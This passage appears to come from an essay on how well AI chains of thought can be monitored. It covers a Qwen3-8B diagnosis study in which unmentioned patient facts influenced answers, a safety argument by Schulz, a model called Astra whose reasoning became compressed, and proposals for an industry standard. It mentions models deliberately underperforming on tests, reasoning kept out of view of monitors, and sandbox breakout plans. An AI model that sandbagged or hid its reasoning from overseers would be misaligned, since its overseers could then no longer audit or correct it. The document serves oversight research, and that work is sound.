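Bürger and colleagues had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then deleted one fact at a time and measured how often the diagnosis stayed correct. As with the hints in the monitoring tests described earlier, comparing the success rates with and without a fact gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers it influenced. This bound averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine", but the chains of thought almost never presented either as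 a reason.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model did its written reasoning first and silently added a fact such as the patient's sex at the end. They let it reason without the fact and inserted the fact only at the point where it had settled on an answer. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence depended on the fact being present during the written reasoning. The fact may have biased many steps slightly, but they leave the mechanism open.

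These are harmless omissions, and the researchers didn't measure which level real misbehavior would reach. They expect monitoring to work at Level 3 when the factor takes enough consecutive passes, but haven't tested that. A plan to break out of a sandbox would probably need sustained attention, but a bias in favor of one patient, applicant or supplier may not.

Schulz proposes a safety argument that depends on this difference. A developer would first show that a model can't do a catastrophic task without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning that makes the task possible. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful in every detail, so an unmentioned thyroid field wouldn't invalidate the argument. A long no-CoT horizon is a bigger problem, because it leaves fewer tasks for which a developer can show that the model needs its chain of thought. Schulz also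 warns that tests without a chain of thought can underestimate a model, either because it deliberately does badly or because nobody tried filler tokens.

### Silent choices, visible calculations

The two forecasts sound like rivals, but a model can follow both at once. Suppose a company asks an agent to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A scores 8 for price and 5 for delivery, and supplier B scores 6 and 9. The agent writes no reasoning and sends this to Python:

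```python
a = 0.7 * 8 + 0.3 * 5
b = 0.7 * 6 + 0.3 * 9
print(a, b)
```

Python returns about 7.1 and 6.9, so A wins. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same result. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, however, the scores would be 6.8 and 7.2, and B would win. The decision therefore depends on the weights, which the model chose in its activations. It may have judged that price matters most, or it may have preferred A and picked weights to suit. The log records the whole calculation, but it doesn't show why the model chose those weights.

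An overseer could still use such a log. The weights are explicit, so a reader can question them, try others and see how close the result was. A model that answered "A" with no program would give the overseer less to check. But the program doesn't replace the sentence in which the model might have explained its preference.

Astra seems to be moving in both directions. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes across context windows and search its earlier messages and tool outputs, so it leaves more in files and logs. It also does more reasoning without writing it down, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testers found its raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", according to The Stack. Software now does the long calculations that used to fill a chain of thought, while the network does the short inferences internally. Both changes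 reduce the role of prose, where models' reasons have most often appeared.

The no-CoT tests don't measure silent reasoning combined with tool use, because they require an immediate answer. A model that can silently do work that takes a person half an hour, and then use an interpreter for the rest, could do far more without prose than its no-CoT horizon implies. Schulz notes that a model barred from using its chain of thought may reason in its reply to the user instead. It could also reason in code comments and files, so a test of silent reasoning with a working interpreter would have to prevent written reasoning in all three places.

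Using external media may also expose the remaining chain of thought to new training pressure. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought, but it has to supervise what they write to people and send to tools. Pachocki argues that this distinction becomes less clear as models mix reasoning with messages and tool calls. A model trained to make those messages and calls acceptable may also learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

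### Commitments and a common standard

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the monitorability of chains of thought a "core goal" of the company's research, but adds that it also needs other ways to audit models. The Stack reports that OpenAI has also promised to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. The company hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

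Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the first reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. That line was never a formal rule. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors, including researchers at several leading companies, urged developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture.

Several people have since asked for something firmer. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared bounds for monitorability, so that none gains an advantage by giving it up. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Pachocki favors mandatory safety bars that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

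Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that strategies which depend on keeping it readable will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful method before a replacement exists. Shavit's argument is stronger for the next few models, since even Achiam considers the effort so far worthwhile. Achiam's objection applies more to a standard that measures only whether the chain of thought is readable.

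A standard would have to define what to measure. A cap on depth between tokens is the easiest to specify, and an auditor with access to the architecture could check it. But if OpenAI is right about the cause, Astra's monitorability fell even though its depth stayed within twice GPT-4's, so a cap alone wouldn't have prevented the fall. A limit on what a model can do without written steps would be closer to the concern and apply to any architecture. But it would be easier to evade, because a model might deliberately do badly on the test, and it would penalize developers for making models generally more capable. Monitors' success at catching planted misbehavior is the most direct measure of the three, but it depends on the scenarios and the monitor.

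### What would favor each forecast

The next few generations of models should provide better evidence than the arguments do.

| Measurement | Evidence for external media | Evidence for hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written steps | Levels off while the horizon with tools keeps growing | Grows as fast as the horizon with tools |
| Accuracy lost when the model has no tools or files | Grows on tasks of a given difficulty | Shrinks |
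| Depth between tokens in frontier models | Stays close to GPT-4's | Rises to many times GPT-4's at several companies |
| Reasons stated before a tool call | Remain detailed, and changing them changes the call | Become rare while the number of calls holds steady or rises |

Tool use could rise whether models explain their choices or make them silently, so a rise alone would be little evidence for either. The last row distinguishes the two cases. Outside researchers can already test for the difference on open models by deleting or altering the prose before a tool call and checking whether the model still writes the same program. For closed models, only the developers can run that test on the raw reasoning.
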